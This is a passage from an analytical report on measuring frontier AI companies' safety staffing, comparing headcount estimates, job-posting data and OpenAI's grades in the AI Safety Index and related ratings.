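The two shares from the field estimate are only loosely comparable. Anthropic's is about four times OpenAI's, and the true gap on that definition may be wider, since Anthropic probably had fewer than 2,000 employees in September 2025. But if OpenAI had 40 technical safety researchers rather than 15, its share would be 1.3%, and most of the gap would disappear.

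Total staff is not comparable between companies either, because they divide their work differently. Denain and Hutcheson studied job advertisements for Epoch AI in March 2026. They found that DeepMind's advertisements revealed little about sales because Google's existing sales organisation distributes its Gemini models. If DeepMind had its own sales force, its safety share would be lower even with the same number of safety researchers. Google presumably also handles some of the abuse and moderation work that OpenAI has to do itself, which lowers DeepMind's share if the count of safety staff includes that work. xAI was advertising 27 jobs preparing human data for training. Other developers tend to outsource this work, so xAI's total includes people whom they would hire through a contractor.

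The advertisements also help explain why OpenAI can add safety staff while their share of the workforce falls. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) reports that sales and related work account for 28% of OpenAI's open roles, up from 18% a year earlier, and research for only 7%. At Anthropic, sales grew from 17% to 31% of open roles, and research was 12%.

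Denain and Hutcheson have no separate category for safety, but their figures allow a rough calculation. OpenAI had 21 open roles for designing its own chips, or 3% of the total, so it was advertising about 700 jobs. About 50 of these were in research. If a fifth of the research jobs were for safety, close to alignment's share of OpenAI's researchers in 2022, that would be ten jobs, or 1.4% of all openings. OpenAI would need about 31 safety hires among the 700 to keep safety's share at 4.4%. Investigators and other safety staff outside research could make up the difference. Denain and Hutcheson also point out that one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none.

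### Companies where safety is everyone's job

In its survey answer, Anthropic says it originated in safety research, lists teams for alignment, interpretability, safeguards and testing for dangerous abilities, and ends the list with "and more". Safety staff at a company like that are hard to count. Suppose two companies each have 2,000 employees. The first has 100 people who work only on safety. The second has no safety team, but every employee spends 5% of their time on safety. Both put the equivalent of 100 full-time employees into safety, but a count of dedicated safety staff would put the first company's share at 5% and the second's at zero.

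Having engineers spend two hours a week on safety might even work better than having a dedicated team, since the people who build a model would be thinking about its risks from the start. It is also much easier to fake, because nobody outside the company can check whether engineers really spend that time on safety. Those hours would probably be cut first before a launch. A dedicated team at least has named members, a manager and papers, and outsiders can notice when it closes.

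This problem now also applies to OpenAI, which merged its safety organisation into research in July 2026. One remedy would be to ask employees in every department to record their hours by purpose for a sample week. Anthropic used a similar method to estimate safety's share of its research compute. The labels would be imperfect, but the estimated hours would be more useful than a list of team names.

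### OpenAI's grades in the AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the Index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, read a file of evidence on each company and gave it letter grades in the domains they knew. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get an overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

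| Domain | OpenAI, December 2025 | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | C− | C | B− | C |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | C+ | B− | C |
| Existential safety | D | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | C+ | C | B | C− |
| Information sharing | B | B− | B+ | B− |
| Overall | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ (2.66) | C (2.01) |

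OpenAI came second, as it had in December. Its overall grade fell from C+ to C, but its score fell by only 0.03, enough to cross a grade boundary. The panel had also changed slightly, and the institute had added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use. So the lower grade is not evidence that OpenAI became less safe. Meta was fourth with a D+, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade.

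The existential safety domain is closest to the narrow definition, since it covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both got a D+ in this domain, the highest grade any company received, but the reviewers thought the whole industry's efforts were inadequate.

### What the indicators measure

None of the 37 indicators measures a company's safety headcount, budget or compute. The two closest are in the existential safety domain. One tracks published research on extreme risks, an output measure with the same problems as any count of papers. The other assesses support for outside researchers through funding, mentoring and access to models.

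Some support for outsiders has a published dollar amount. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) lists OpenAI's $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman AI and a contribution of unknown size to an industry safety fund. In its 2026 survey answers, OpenAI mentioned $2 million in grants for research on AI and mental health, and a $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation, which is to spend at least $1 billion of it within a year of March 2026.

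The $25 billion is far more than OpenAI could plausibly spend on the salaries of 200 people, but it covers health and curing disease as well as technical work on "AI resilience". In its answer, OpenAI didn't say how much would go to each. The Foundation will also spend some of the money on outside organisations, so even the AI part should be counted separately from the company's own safety staff.

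The 2024 edition assessed OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge under governance, as a test of whether the company kept its public commitments. Its evidence sheet mentions "a specific amount" of compute without giving the 20% figure, and includes Leike's complaint that managers had denied his team resources. A reviewer could mark OpenAI down on that evidence without knowing how much compute the team had received.

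Several other indicators give credit for steps that take little work or money. The Index recommends that OpenAI commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold, and OpenAI said in the survey that it had no written policy requiring this. Adopting one would take only a little legal and staff time. Companies also get credit for filling in the survey, even if they leave out the number of safety staff.

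### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

Two other projects rate the same companies, and the Index uses material from both. SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, rates the safety frameworks that companies publish. It looks at how the companies identify risks, set measurable thresholds, plan safeguards and assign responsibility. The Index uses SaferAI's list of indicators for its safety frameworks domain and draws on SaferAI's evidence, but the Index's own reviewers decide the grades.

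These ratings cover written rules. A company with an excellent document and ten people to carry it out could score higher than one with a vague document and 500 people. Responsibility for risk is the rated area closest to staffing, but a company can show who is responsible for a risk by naming one executive as its owner.

AI Lab Watch, run by Zach Stein-Perlman, assesses what developers do to avert catastrophic risks. It was last updated in September 2025, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's reorganisations in 2026. The Index used AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research, adding later work and papers from companies that AI Lab Watch didn't cover. Because of this overlap, agreement among the three ratings is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

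### Why a good grade is not evidence of a high share

The grades agree with the staff counts at the extremes. OpenAI has about 200 safety staff and a C, while xAI has a handful and an F. The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence" of a meaningful safety team at xAI and recommends that it build a substantial one. The grades match staff counts less well in the middle of the table. In December 2025, xAI and Z.ai had almost the same score, 1.17 and 1.12, although Z.ai reported 20–30 safety staff and xAI had reported only four that summer.

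Grades are also meant to be independent of a company's size. Hiring more salespeople lowers the share of OpenAI's staff who work on safety, but it doesn't change the company's test results, frameworks or published research, so reviewers have no reason to lower its grade. Size may even help, because a larger company can afford more testers, and OpenAI leads in risk assessment partly because it runs a wider range of tests than its rivals.

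Openness also has a large effect on the ratings. The institute relies mainly on what companies disclose, cannot verify most of it, and admits it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A secretive company with a large safety team would probably score worse than an open company with a small one. That could favor OpenAI over DeepMind, which left the question about its teams blank in both editions.

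Grades can also fall for reasons unrelated to resources. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause development. This is a serious criticism, but a company can drop such a commitment while expanding its alignment team.

According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI responded to the December edition by saying that it invested heavily in frontier safety research, but it gave no figures. The institute could make such replies easier to check by adding one indicator for the number of full-time-equivalent safety staff, divided into product safety and long-term research, alongside the company's total staff. It already asks for most of this information. It could also give no credit for answers that omit the numbers.
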